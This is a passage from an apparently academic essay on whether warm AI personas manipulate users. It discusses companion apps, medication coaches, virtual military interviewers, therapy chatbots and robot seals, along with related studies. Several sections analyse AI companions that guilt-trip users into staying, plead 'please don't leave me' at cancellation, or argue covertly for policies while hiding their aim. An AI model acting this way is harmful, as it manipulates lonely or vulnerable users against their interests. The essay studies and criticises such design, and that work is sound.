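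Some philosophers reject the presumption that manipulation is wrong. Shlomo Cohen counts much of the tact that eases social life as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. Sarah Buss argues that it is often benign, that romantic love may require it, and that it usually leaves people to make their own choices. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

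Much of this disagreement comes from how widely people define manipulation. A wide definition makes it easier to show that a persona manipulates, but harder to show that this is wrong. Klenk's definition covers almost any warm persona that a company chose purely for its effect on renewals, but it also covers the parent singing to the toddler. The definition from Susser and colleagues covers fewer personas, all of which covertly interfere with a decision that users think is their own. If critics of companion apps use Klenk's definition to show that a persona manipulates, they need an objection that applies to that persona and can't just borrow the reasons Susser and colleagues give for objecting to hidden influence.

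The point at which charm becomes manipulation may depend on the kind of relationship a persona offers. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties. Noggle similarly holds that genuine friendship requires people to renounce manipulation. Customers expect some salesmanship in a shop, but a persona presented as a friend invites users to lower their guard. A company that then uses the persona to retain customers violates the terms of the relationship it offered.

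### Nurses, teachers and flight attendants

Employers also train people to be warm and pay them for it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), for which she studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. The airline taught them to treat the cabin like their own living room and the passengers like guests, so that passengers would fly with it again. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers put on an expression, from deep acting, in which they try to bring about the feeling itself. If such training is acceptable, objecting to a warm AI persona may seem unfair.

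A flight attendant's smile, however, usually means roughly what passengers think it means. They expect her to help if they feel ill, which she will, but not to miss them after the flight. When workers use deep acting, trying to feel the emotions they display, the warmth is also partly real. A nurse who is kind because her job requires it can still worry about a frightened patient on her way home. Teachers may feign enthusiasm for fractions, but it gets pupils interested in fractions, whereas an AI companion's enthusiasm gets users interested in the companion itself. Human workers can also refuse instructions. Some nurses would object if a hospital told them to make patients feel guilty about going home, but a persona has only the limits that its developer and deployer gave it.

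The comparison shows that warmth is not wrong merely because an employer asks for it. It also favours AI in one respect. Hochschild worried that workers who sold their feelings for a living could become estranged from them, and a persona can do this work without exposing a person to that risk.

But professionals can manipulate too. The encyclopedia quotes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a physician makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug, and the patient, though unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms. They count this as manipulation because it is awkward and difficult for the patient to resist, though not so difficult as to be coercion. A medication coach that sounded hurt about a missed pill would apply the same kind of pressure, and the fact that some doctors do this is a poor reason to build it into an app.

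### Novels and mascots

Novels and films make people cry over characters who don't exist, and hardly anyone objects. The encyclopedia cites drama as a setting where playing on people's emotions may not be wrong at all. Defenders of companion apps can describe them as interactive fiction, and that description fits the Character.AI users who write and edit their own characters.

The comparison with fiction works as long as the appeal stays inside the story. A reader who grieves for Anna Karenina can't do anything for her, and the publisher doesn't ask for anything on her behalf. If a publisher rented out an e-book by the month, and its heroine begged readers by name not to cancel because she would be all alone, they would still know she was fictional, but they would be paying to spare her from loneliness. An AI companion's plea at the cancellation screen is much the same. Unlike a book, an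 app can also continue the story after the user closes it, by sending "I miss you" to a phone among messages from real friends.

People grow fond of brand mascots, such as cartoon tigers that sell cereal. Sunstein thinks advertising that works through such associations can be manipulative, but often only mildly. He discusses a television drama in which the advertising man Don Draper persuades Kodak to present its slide projector as a time machine that takes families back to where they were loved. Viewers of a real advertisement like this would know that it was trying to sell them a projector. On the account of Susser and colleagues, this counts in the advertiser's favour because the viewers are right about its aim.

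Mascots also can't tell when a particular viewer is lonely. Susser and colleagues think manipulative practices are more worrying when they target an individual's weaknesses. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document that described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt insecure. Facebook called the report misleading. A companion that asks new users about their mental health has similar information, although Joshi and colleagues found no evidence of such targeting.

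The comparison may also be a stronger argument against advertising than for companion apps. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising the manipulation of consumer desire. Michael Phillips later gathered evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power. The same could be true of personas, whose average effects in the UK trials were mostly modest. But an average can conceal large effects on a few users, and people in those trials had only four weeks to become attached.

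### Neutral tones influence people too

Every assistant must have some tone, and even an impersonal one affects people, as the flood-budget experiment showed. A deployer might argue that if influence is unavoidable, choosing a warm tone cannot be wrong.

The encyclopedia uses the example of a crowded subway train to answer a similar defence of nudges. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The reply is sound, but a deployer has to choose a tone deliberately, and the example doesn't show which one to choose.

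For Noggle and Klenk, whether a choice of tone is manipulative depends on the reason for it. A deployer could choose a tone because it best helps users understand the answers, or because it makes them feel they owe the persona another visit. Choosing for the second reason is manipulative on both accounts, even if both reasons lead to the same tone.

Outsiders could not tell these two deployers apart by reading conversations. Noggle accepts that it is hard to know whether someone has acted manipulatively, because this depends on what they believed and intended. Companies may be easier to judge than strangers because they keep records. The instructions given to the model and the measures used to compare personas would often show what the company was trying to achieve.

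### The robot, the coach and the companion

The table applies the four accounts to the three invented cases.

| Manipulation as | Army's robot | Medication coach | Subscription companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if crews know why it has a friendly voice | No, if patients know who runs it and why it is warm | Yes, when users take a retention message for simple affection |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Yes, if the army wants more affection than it thinks a machine merits | Yes, if it relies on patients wrongly believing that someone is pleased | Yes, when it causes guilt that the company thinks is misplaced |
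| Too little appeal to reflection | Mildly | Mildly, but more so if pleasing the coach replaces thinking about the drug | Yes, especially when users are trying to cancel |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the army cares only that the voice gets robots cleaned | Yes, if the service cares only that warmth gets pills taken | Yes, if the company cares only that affection gets subscriptions renewed |

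Affection that makes crews clean the robot may also make them hesitate to risk it, and the army itself thinks that hesitation is inappropriate. On Noggle's account, the friendly voice is not manipulative if the army only wants to draw attention to maintenance, which is important. A plain warning that the battery is low gives crews a reason they can check, and would not be manipulative on any of the four accounts.

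Much depends on who runs the medication coach. Patients can easily guess that a health service wants them to take their medicine. If the drug's manufacturer secretly ran the coach under the health service's name, its influence would be hidden, as the alcohol lobby's is in the cigarette example. Noggle's account raises another problem even if the health service is open about its role. On his account, a coach that succeeds by making patients think somebody is pleased with them is manipulative, because it uses a false belief to produce a desire, even though the desire is sensible. This is true even though the coach may seem similar to a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring patients' desires into line with what they already believe they should do, which Noggle does not object to.

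The accounts differ most on the subscription companion's openly emotional pleas. "Please don't leave me" on a cancellation screen is clearly manipulation for Noggle and Klenk, and probably for Sunstein. For Susser and colleagues, it is not manipulation if the user recognises it as a guilt trip. Their account applies better to a fond "good morning" that the company sends because it has found that recipients are more likely to renew.

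## What users can and cannot consent to

Consent can make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon may cut into patients who have agreed to an operation, and a magician may deceive people who have bought tickets to a magic show. A deployer could likewise argue that a manipulative persona wrongs nobody if users have agreed to it. But that argument depends on exactly what users have agreed to, since someone who lets a dentist examine a tooth has not agreed to have it pulled.

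They might agree to any of four things:

1. talking to an AI
2. talking to a persona that someone designed to be likeable
3. the deployer goal that the likeability serves
4. the persona's effects on them over weeks or months

Agreeing to one aspect of an AI companion does not mean agreeing to the others. A new subscriber to a companion app knows she is talking to an AI and probably guesses that someone made it charming on purpose. She may not know that its affectionate-sounding "good morning" is there to get her to renew. Nobody, including the company, knows how attached she will be in six months.

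Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting salad at eye level. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate facts about the surroundings (the salad is at eye level), facts about their effect (people choose what they see first) and facts about the nudger (someone put the salad there for that reason). A subscriber can see for herself that her companion is affectionate, but she usually depends on the company to tell her what the affection does and why it is there.

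### What "you are talking to an AI" leaves out

The usual notice, which disclosure laws increasingly require, tells users only that they are talking to an AI. Very few users are unaware of this, as Michal Luria told Karpas, and an experiment in July 2026 supports this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked briefly to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the policy to argue for, the method of persuasion and an order to conceal its aim.

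In every group, 98–99% of participants knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered seeing one. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with one. The label did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Among those who had read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

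Telling people the chatbot's purpose therefore protected them in a way that telling them it was a chatbot did not. The result comes from one short political conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so it may not hold for a companion that someone has talked to for months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such disclosures. They could not tell which part of the disclosure mattered, and learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim would put most people on their guard.

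Knowing about an influence often doesn't stop it, because the response doesn't depend on a false belief. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Freire and colleagues suggest that language has a similar effect, which they call "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. One young adult interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* used to send his companion photographs of the terrible meals at his workplace, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said they both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". Another participant suspected that the platform sent her companion's unprompted messages partly to get her to chat, but she still came to feel that the companion needed her company.

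Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might even strengthen the bond. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and that confiding creates closeness. They also fear that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel lonelier. They base their argument on related research, not a test of reminders, and call for studies of when reminders help. Their argument still gives deployers a reason not to interrupt someone in distress with a stock notice.

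People can also resist an influence they know nothing about. De Marco and Douglas imagine Jacob, an athlete whose employer has secretly put unhealthy snacks at eye level in the cafeteria. Jacob always looks for the healthy option, so he finds it and never notices the nudge. Similarly, a user with a firm bedtime may close the app on time without knowing about retention tactics. But this protects people who already have firm plans, and someone who opens a companion app because they have nothing to do that evening may have none.

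### Announcing the purpose

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, borrowed the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which they interpret as barring a government from adopting a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Applied to personas, the test is whether a persona would still work, and users would still accept it, if the deployer announced the persona's purpose.

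On the first question, the evidence about nudges is fairly encouraging. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed the experiments and found that telling people about a nudge generally did not weaken it, contrary to the philosopher Luc Bovens's suggestion that nudges "work best in the dark". In one exception, the share of people who gave part of a bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. However, when researchers checked people's understanding of the disclosure, often only about half or fewer had understood it, which may be why some nudges still worked. Most of the nudges also served purposes that people tend to approve of, such as charity and healthy eating, whereas there was reason to hide the political chatbot's purpose.

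An influence that stops working when people know about it is not always wrong. A surprise party, for instance, fails if the guest finds out. Continuing to work after disclosure does not make an influence acceptable either, as Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue about nudges in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. For example, a father who tells his daughter that he is about to make her feel guilty may still succeed.

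In the invented cases, much depends on how complete the announcement is. The army could tell crews that the robot has a friendly voice so that they will take better care of it. The voice would probably still have that effect, since the bomb-disposal crews who named their robots knew the names were partly a joke. But an honest announcement would add that teams in a simulation were less willing to risk a personified robot. Some crews might then ask for a plain voice, and the army would want to know that before issuing the robots.

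The health service could tell patients that the coach sounds pleased about each pill to encourage them, that nobody will be disappointed if they stop, and that their doctor needs to hear about side effects. Most patients would probably accept this. Telling them might weaken the encouragement a little, but it would make side effects easier to report. If the drug's manufacturer ran the coach, the manufacturer would also have to say that it earns money for every month a patient stays on the drug, which would give patients good reason to check the coach's advice with someone else.

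The subscription company could say that it made the companion affectionate because users enjoy affection, and that it earns more the longer they stay. Many subscribers would accept that, much as readers accept that a novelist hopes to sell a sequel. Few would accept being told that the companion will claim to be lonely when they try to cancel, because this stops some people from cancelling. Yet the claim might still work on someone who had been told about it, so the company could pass the first question, whether the tactic works once disclosed, and fail the second, whether users would accept it.

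These are guesses about how people would react, but a deployer could check them by showing the announcement to a random half of its new users. The results might not favor the deployer. In the political experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions rated it about five points colder, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The test also relies on deployers to describe their purposes honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

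### Whether the first day's consent lasts

People sign up for a persona when its conversations are new, and the UK trials suggest that some later want the conversations more while liking them less. They could not have weighed this when they signed up. Many people never decide to start a relationship with a chatbot. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) cites an MIT study in which people had formed bonds with chatbots over time without setting out to find a companion. The paper calls the resulting weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities" because they develop through the conversations, whereas the law usually protects groups whose vulnerability can be identified beforehand.

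A company could reasonably argue that subscribers renew their consent every month by staying, as long as leaving is easy. The harder it is to leave, the less staying is evidence of what the user would choose freely. If De Freitas is right about caregiving, a companion that seems to need its user makes leaving harder. One man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* decided to leave the app Kindroid but went back because its characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked. A woman who had planned to delete her companion after an exam began to doubt her decision during their farewell conversation.

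Attachment may also change what people want next. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who were sadder about losing the AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and the link was stronger with warm personas. This is only a correlation, so people who already wanted a companion may have felt the loss more.

Human relationships also change people's wishes without anyone renewing their consent, but a friend doesn't usually adjust their personality according to which version makes people stay, and a friend has something to lose too. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, adds that a company can rewrite a companion at any time, and the user can't hold it accountable within the relationship. Replika's users had agreed to a persona that the company could replace, and they found this out when it removed erotic roleplay in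 2023.

Lange doubts that disclosure solves this problem, comparing it to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Christian to words that were not his, and Cyrano would still not be part of the romance. Terms of service do not solve the problem either, just as a financial adviser who has spent months encouraging a client to rely on her can't cancel the resulting obligations by pointing to a disclaimer.

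Lange concludes that companies have a weighty reason, which other considerations can outweigh, not to design companions that invite the expectations of a personal relationship while the company keeps this power. The argument is strongest for users who form such expectations. Someone who treats the companion as a game may expect no more loyalty from it than from other software. For users who do expect more, Lange proposes that companies give advance notice of updates that alter a personality, let users temporarily opt out, and avoid lines such as "I'll always be here for you" unless they are willing to honor them.

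### Renewable consent and adjustable warmth

A company could also ask for consent again after a month and at intervals from then on. The app could show how much time and money the user has spent and ask whether to continue, on a plain screen without the persona's voice. In the strictest version, the subscription would end unless the user chose to renew it. These checks would help people who had drifted into paying for something they no longer enjoyed. They would do less for people who were already attached, because the attachment they were meant to assess would influence their answers. Many users would probably click through the screen, as they do with cookie notices.

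Users could set limits on their first day, such as an hour a day or no messages after midnight. If they later want more, it is unclear which decision should count. They set the original limits before they became attached, but they have since gained experience and are entitled to change their minds. Waiting a day before a looser limit takes effect would respect both decisions.

A user who turned a very warm persona down a little could become more attached, because moderate warmth produced more attachment than the warmest setting in the UK trial. Users could not tell this from a scale marked from "cool" to "warm". Settings for particular behaviours would be easier to understand, such as whether the companion may message first, say that it missed the user, or ask the user to stay. Companies would still choose the defaults, and a user who is already attached may experience any reduction as a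 loss. Lange notes that companies would lose their power entirely if users ran the companion on their own computers and controlled its character themselves, though few people have the skill or the inclination.

### Children and people with dementia

Children can understand that they are talking to a machine, but that is a small part of what they would be consenting to. A twelve-year-old can hardly judge how a year of affectionate messages from an app might affect later friendships, and adults know little about this either. De Freitas and colleagues think adolescents may be more vulnerable to emotional influence because they are still developing, but their experiments on farewells did not test this. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, but they have usually seen little of the app, and a parent who approves it as a homework helper has not agreed to its use as a confidant.

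A chatbot's design has to protect users when consent is not enough. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* advises designers of chatbots for teenagers not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy. A chatbot should not express jealousy or distress when a teenager leaves, and should let conversations end naturally. The main advantage of these rules over a notice is that the teenager doesn't have to do anything.

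Someone with dementia may understand a notice in the morning and have forgotten it by lunch, and people can't withdraw consent they don't remember giving. But dementia rarely removes every ability at once, and doctors in many countries assess capacity one decision at a time. A woman who can't understand a subscription may still show clearly whether she enjoys a voice that asks about her childhood. Her earlier wishes can guide the relatives who decide for her, but if the voice now upsets her, that should count as a refusal even if she once agreed to it. Relatives and care homes also have their own interests, such as wanting a quiet afternoon, and robot pets in dementia care raise the same problem.

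### Lonely or distressed users

MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* asks whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when for many "the alternative is nothing at all". Having no alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient with only one treatment available can still agree to it, and it would be cruel to tell lonely people that their loneliness disqualifies them from choosing company. But people with no alternative are in a poor position to refuse bad terms, such as a companion that pleads with them when they try to cancel. A provider that knows this has more reason to offer fair terms, as a doctor does with a patient who can't go elsewhere.

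Distress also weakens consent by narrowing attention to immediate relief. Someone who signs up at two in the morning after a break-up may agree to almost anything that promises comfort. An app could let that person start talking immediately and ask about subscriptions and personal history another day.

### Soldiers and employees

Soldiers agree to obey lawful orders when they enlist, which gives an army authority to decide what equipment they use. But it is a stretch to infer that they have also agreed to let the army influence their affections. Asking each crew would not fully solve the problem, because soldiers may hesitate to refuse something their commander wants. An army could ask people who have recently left the service, and are free to speak, whether they would have accepted the robot's friendly voice had they known its purpose. It could also fit the robot with a switch for a plain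 voice and not record who uses the switch.

Civilian employees can resign, but few would give up a salary over the tone of a chatbot. If a company gives its staff a friendly assistant that asks how they are feeling, and managers read summaries of the answers, an employee who declines to chat may worry about seeming uncooperative. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that employees want the system. Ordinary workplace nudges are easier to escape. *Defaults at Work* describes a field experiment that used default settings to get office staff to stand at adjustable desks, and anyone who disliked standing could lower the desk. It also notes that the disclosure of nudges had not been studied in real workplaces. A union or staff council could negotiate over a persona with less fear than a single employee, and could insist that the assistant do its job equally well for people who never confide in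 it.

### The case for letting adults choose

Most people who use companion apps do so voluntarily, and many are adults who know what they want. They may knowingly choose an affectionate persona, including one that a company designed to make them fond of it. People are free to take up boxing or pursue a hopeless love affair, which can hurt them more. Denying adults this choice for their own good is paternalistic, and it can be insulting when the people making the rules have plenty of company themselves.

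Many users also report that they benefit. The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge reports a UK survey of 750 people in which nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support. It quotes a TikTok user who said that ChatGPT alone had made her less anxious about dating, health and her career. Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, note that romantic companions may offer support to people who could not otherwise get it because of social anxiety, trauma or where they live. Some people might use the companion to practise for a human relationship. Teo and colleagues add that people exercise their autonomy partly by seeking connection with others, and that most documented conversations with companions have been harmless.

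The UK trials' finding that a warmer persona had no average benefit to wellbeing is a weak argument against letting adults choose one. Some people may still benefit a great deal, and adults don't have to show that a pleasure improves their health to be allowed it.

The objection is weaker against rules that help people choose. Subscribers who are told why their companion says it missed them can still enjoy hearing it. A company that withholds the reason can hardly claim to be defending their autonomy. Users may want this protection. In *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' views on love with AI, one participant accepted that guidelines were necessary but wanted people to be free to build emotional connections without excessive control. Participants also worried about emotional manipulation and financial exploitation.

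A ban on companions pleading with users at the cancellation screen would restrict some adults who enjoy a dramatic companion. A company could accommodate them by making the pleas opt-in and keeping the cancellation screen out of the role-play. A legal limit on how affectionate a companion may be with any adult would be much harder to defend, because it would override the choice of people who understood the persona's purpose and still wanted it.

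## Whose interests the persona serves

A deployer can answer many objections to engineered attachment if its users share its goal and the assistant's warmth is what achieves it. A clinic that makes its assistant likeable so that patients finish their treatment seems very different from a company that does so to sell another month's subscription.

### Shared, neutral and opposed goals

A deployer goal is shared when achieving it also gives users something they want. It is neutral when users neither gain nor lose, as when a company wants anonymous recordings to improve its speech recognition. It is opposed when achieving it leaves users worse off.

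Users and deployers share many goals only up to a point. A lonely man may benefit from half an hour with an AI companion before bed, get nothing from the next hour, and lose sleep by staying up for another. He and the company agree about the first half hour, but whether they agree about the rest depends on how the company makes money. If he pays a flat subscription, the company pays for the computing power used in the extra hours and earns nothing from them, unless they make him more likely to renew. If the company sells advertising, it earns more the longer he stays.

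A new business model can therefore set the deployer's goals against the user's while the persona stays the same. Suppose a university gives new students an AI companion to help them through a lonely first term, and judges it by whether they have made friends by spring. Every evening the companion asks how the day went. When the grant runs out, the start-up that built the companion begins charging students a monthly fee. Students who have made friends tend to cancel, so the company now loses money when the companion does what the university wanted. Later the company replaces the fee with advertising and needs students to talk for as long as possible. The companion still asks how the day went, but the conversation now fills an evening the student might have spent with friends.

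Students would have trouble noticing the change because they would still be talking to a character they had learned to trust when it was trustworthy. One way to check whose interests a persona serves is to ask whether the deployer would be pleased if users stopped needing it. The university would be pleased, but a company that depends on renewals would not.

Neutral goals are less safe than they sound, because a company that only wants recordings could get everything it needs from users who were becoming unhappy and might never find out. A clinic whose patients get worse is failing by its own standard, so it has a reason to investigate.

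### Virtual interviewers for service members

US service members returning from deployment answer mental health questions on an official form, the Post-Deployment Health Assessment. Their answers go into their military health records, and many worry that they will lose a job placement or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested whether service members would disclose more to a virtual human, an animated interviewer that talks with people from a screen.

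The interviewer started with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about symptoms and finished with happier subjects. By design, it nodded, asked people to say more and offered sympathy, with phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". In *SimSensei Kiosk*, DeVault, Artstein and colleagues write that a virtual interviewer from the same institute was designed to make users feel comfortable sharing information.

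In the first study, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan answered questions about three core PTSD symptoms on the official form, on an anonymised computer version and in the interview. On average, they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised version and 0.79 to the interviewer.

A second study compared the anonymised version with the interview among 126 current and former service members, this time using the same wording for both. The difference was much smaller (1.05 symptoms against 1.21) and could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It came entirely from people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.17 symptoms on the computer and 0.53 to the interviewer. If the result is real, it is useful because ordinary screening is most likely to miss these people.

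Neither study shows that the interviewer's warmth led people to report more symptoms, because neither tested an interviewer without it. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended questions may have encouraged people to disclose more. Everyone also completed the anonymised version before the interview, which gave them time to think about their answers. The studies treated additional symptoms as more honest reporting without checking them against a clinician's diagnosis. The absence of a human listener may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Lucas and colleagues cite, people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they believed it was automated than when they believed a person was operating it.

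Soldiers whose symptoms are discovered may get treatment, and the army benefits if they recover. But the researchers in these studies replaced participants' names with code numbers and promised that nobody outside the research team would see the recordings. An army that used the interviewer for routine screening would want to know which soldiers had symptoms. If it added their answers to their records, disclosing symptoms would carry the same risks as on the official form, and a sympathetic listener would make those risks easier to forget. The army's goal would then be opposed to the interests of a soldier who lost a clearance as a result, even though the interviewer had behaved exactly as it did in the study.

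The army has a legitimate interest in knowing whether someone who handles explosives is fit to do so. It can assess this through an examination that soldiers recognise as official and in which they know their answers have consequences.

Lucas and colleagues, whose research DARPA and the US Army funded, suggest that virtual humans could also elicit honest performance evaluations at work. An employee who tells a sympathetic virtual human what she thinks of her manager may lose a promotion and get nothing in return. To avoid this risk, an employer could have an outside organization hold the answers and release only totals for large groups.

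SimCoach, an online character for US service members and veterans, lets users decide whether to see a clinician. *Clinical Virtual Reality tools to advance the prevention, assessment, and treatment* reports that its designers wanted to reach people who feared that seeking help would harm their careers. SimCoach asks anonymous users about their symptoms, directs them to information, and helps them find a clinician if they want one. Soldiers can therefore get help without telling the army anything, though the army learns less as a result.

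### Therapy chatbots and the bond with the user

Psychotherapists have long studied the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and methods. Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to do better. Companies that make therapy chatbots have therefore measured whether users form an alliance with software.

In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave a standard alliance questionnaire to 1,205 users of the Wysa app who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, these users rated their bond with the chatbot at an average of 3.98 out of 5. The average alliance score was higher three days later, but only 226 users answered again, probably those who liked the app most. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established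 With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) made a similar case for the chatbot Woebot by comparing its users' scores with published scores for other forms of therapy, including therapy in person. Darcy, Daniels and their colleagues all worked at Woebot Health, and some of the Wysa study's authors worked for the company that makes Wysa.

The questionnaire is a poor fit for chatbots because it rates the bond partly by whether patients feel that the therapist likes and appreciates them. A human therapist may actually feel that way, but a high score from a chatbot's user may partly measure a false belief that the chatbot's manner has encouraged.

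Emotional bonds with chatbots seem to be common. In a diary study, *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, 18 of 26 participants described a light or strong emotional bond with at least one chatbot. These included 7 of the 12 participants with low wellbeing and 11 of the 14 others, so bonding was not limited to people who were struggling.

It is less clear that the bond helps people recover. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, a randomised trial, two weeks of using Woebot moderately reduced depression. Some users called it "a friend" or a "fun little dude", although its designers had deliberately given it a robotic name. But the trial did not test Woebot without its friendly character, so the therapeutic exercises could account for the whole improvement. Earlier apps for depression had produced larger improvements,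 though over longer periods. A company could test whether the character helps by giving all users the same exercises and adding the friendly character for a randomly chosen group.

Patients and companies both gain when a patient recovers, but the company may also lose a paying customer. A health insurer that pays for each recovery wants patients to finish therapy, while a company that charges by the month loses revenue when they do. Human therapists who charge by the session face the same conflict, but a professional body can discipline those who keep patients in therapy for the money.

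### A robot seal in dementia care

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its flippers, blinks, cries and responds to its name. Care homes use it to calm and cheer people with dementia, who often become agitated and may otherwise receive drugs with harmful side effects.

The most informative trial compared the working PARO seal with one whose robotic functions were disabled. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes with 415 residents to use the working seal, the disabled seal or neither. Residents in the two seal groups spent 15 minutes alone with a seal, three times a week for ten weeks, and researchers coded videos of their behavior.

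Residents looked at the working seal considerably more than at the disabled one and talked to it slightly more, but after ten weeks the two groups did not differ detectably in mood or agitation. The working seal gave residents more pleasure than the disabled one in the first week, but no longer did by the fifth. Compared with usual care, the working seal slightly increased pleasure and slightly reduced agitation on video. Staff ratings, which were often incomplete, showed no effect on agitation. Little of the benefit remained five weeks after the sessions ended.

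Much of PARO's effect on residents' mood may therefore have come from having something soft and appealing to hold. Its responses, the closest thing it has to a persona, mainly held residents' attention. Aged Care Guide's *New research shows that robotic animals could be the way to go* gives PARO's price as $8,500. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy can be effective when money is short.

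Residents in the trial who had the working seal also showed more anger than those with usual care in the first and fifth weeks. Moyle and colleagues attribute most of this anger to a few people who were upset when PARO interrupted them, when other residents kept handling it, or when a researcher took it away. They accept that the anger may be an adverse effect.

Combined results from other studies are somewhat more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises a meta-analysis of 14 studies of PARO, other robots and lifelike dolls, involving 1,256 people. Agitation fell and mood improved, but depression, anxiety and quality of life did not change detectably.

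Care staff may gain as much as residents. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared Japanese group homes that put PARO in the common room for an hour once a week with homes that did so three times a week. After a month, staff-reported burden had fallen by 3.3 points more in the homes with three sessions. Residents' symptoms also improved more there, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .068). The pandemic ended the trial with 85 residents instead of the planned 147, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit to them. The evidence of a benefit to staff is also weak, because staff knew how often their home used PARO and every home used it.

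Relief for staff can also help residents, because less tired carers may be kinder. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* reviews the evidence for this "double-benefit argument", which holds that devices can both make care more efficient and improve residents' lives. The argument depends on what a care home does with the time it saves. Residents benefit if staff spend that time talking to someone who has had no visitors, but if the owner employs fewer staff, residents may have a robotic seal for company instead of a person. Moyle and colleagues want homes to use PARO, the robotic seal, only when staff are busy or a resident needs comfort, and not to replace staff time.

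### Companions and loneliness

The best evidence that warmth itself produces a benefit comes from an experiment on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie. Another was an assistant that would discuss any topic but replied formally and without emotion. The third could only do arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar.

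On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after talking to Jessie and by 2.1 after talking to the formal assistant. It did not fall after talking to the third chatbot. People also felt more "heard" by Jessie than by the assistant (71 points versus 25). A statistical analysis linked most of Jessie's advantage to this feeling and a smaller part to the impression that Jessie was better at conversation.

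However, the experiment changed more than warmth. Unlike Jessie, the assistant had no personal name, displayed "Processing your request, please wait" before each reply, and labelled every message as AI-generated. Like the UK trials, the experiment compared a warm persona with one that researchers had made unusually cold, so an ordinary polite chatbot might have done nearly as well as Jessie.

The relief also seems to be short-lived. It did not build up over the same team's week-long experiment, in which loneliness declined no faster from day to day than in a control group who only answered questions about it. This is compatible with the UK trials' finding that a month of warmth brought no psychosocial benefit.

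UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam put students in a better mood than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness.

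Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suggests that people also need to give support, and the students reciprocated more often when talking to a person. If Li is right, companies may be tempted to give AI companions troubles for users to help with. That might make users feel needed, though nobody would receive their help.

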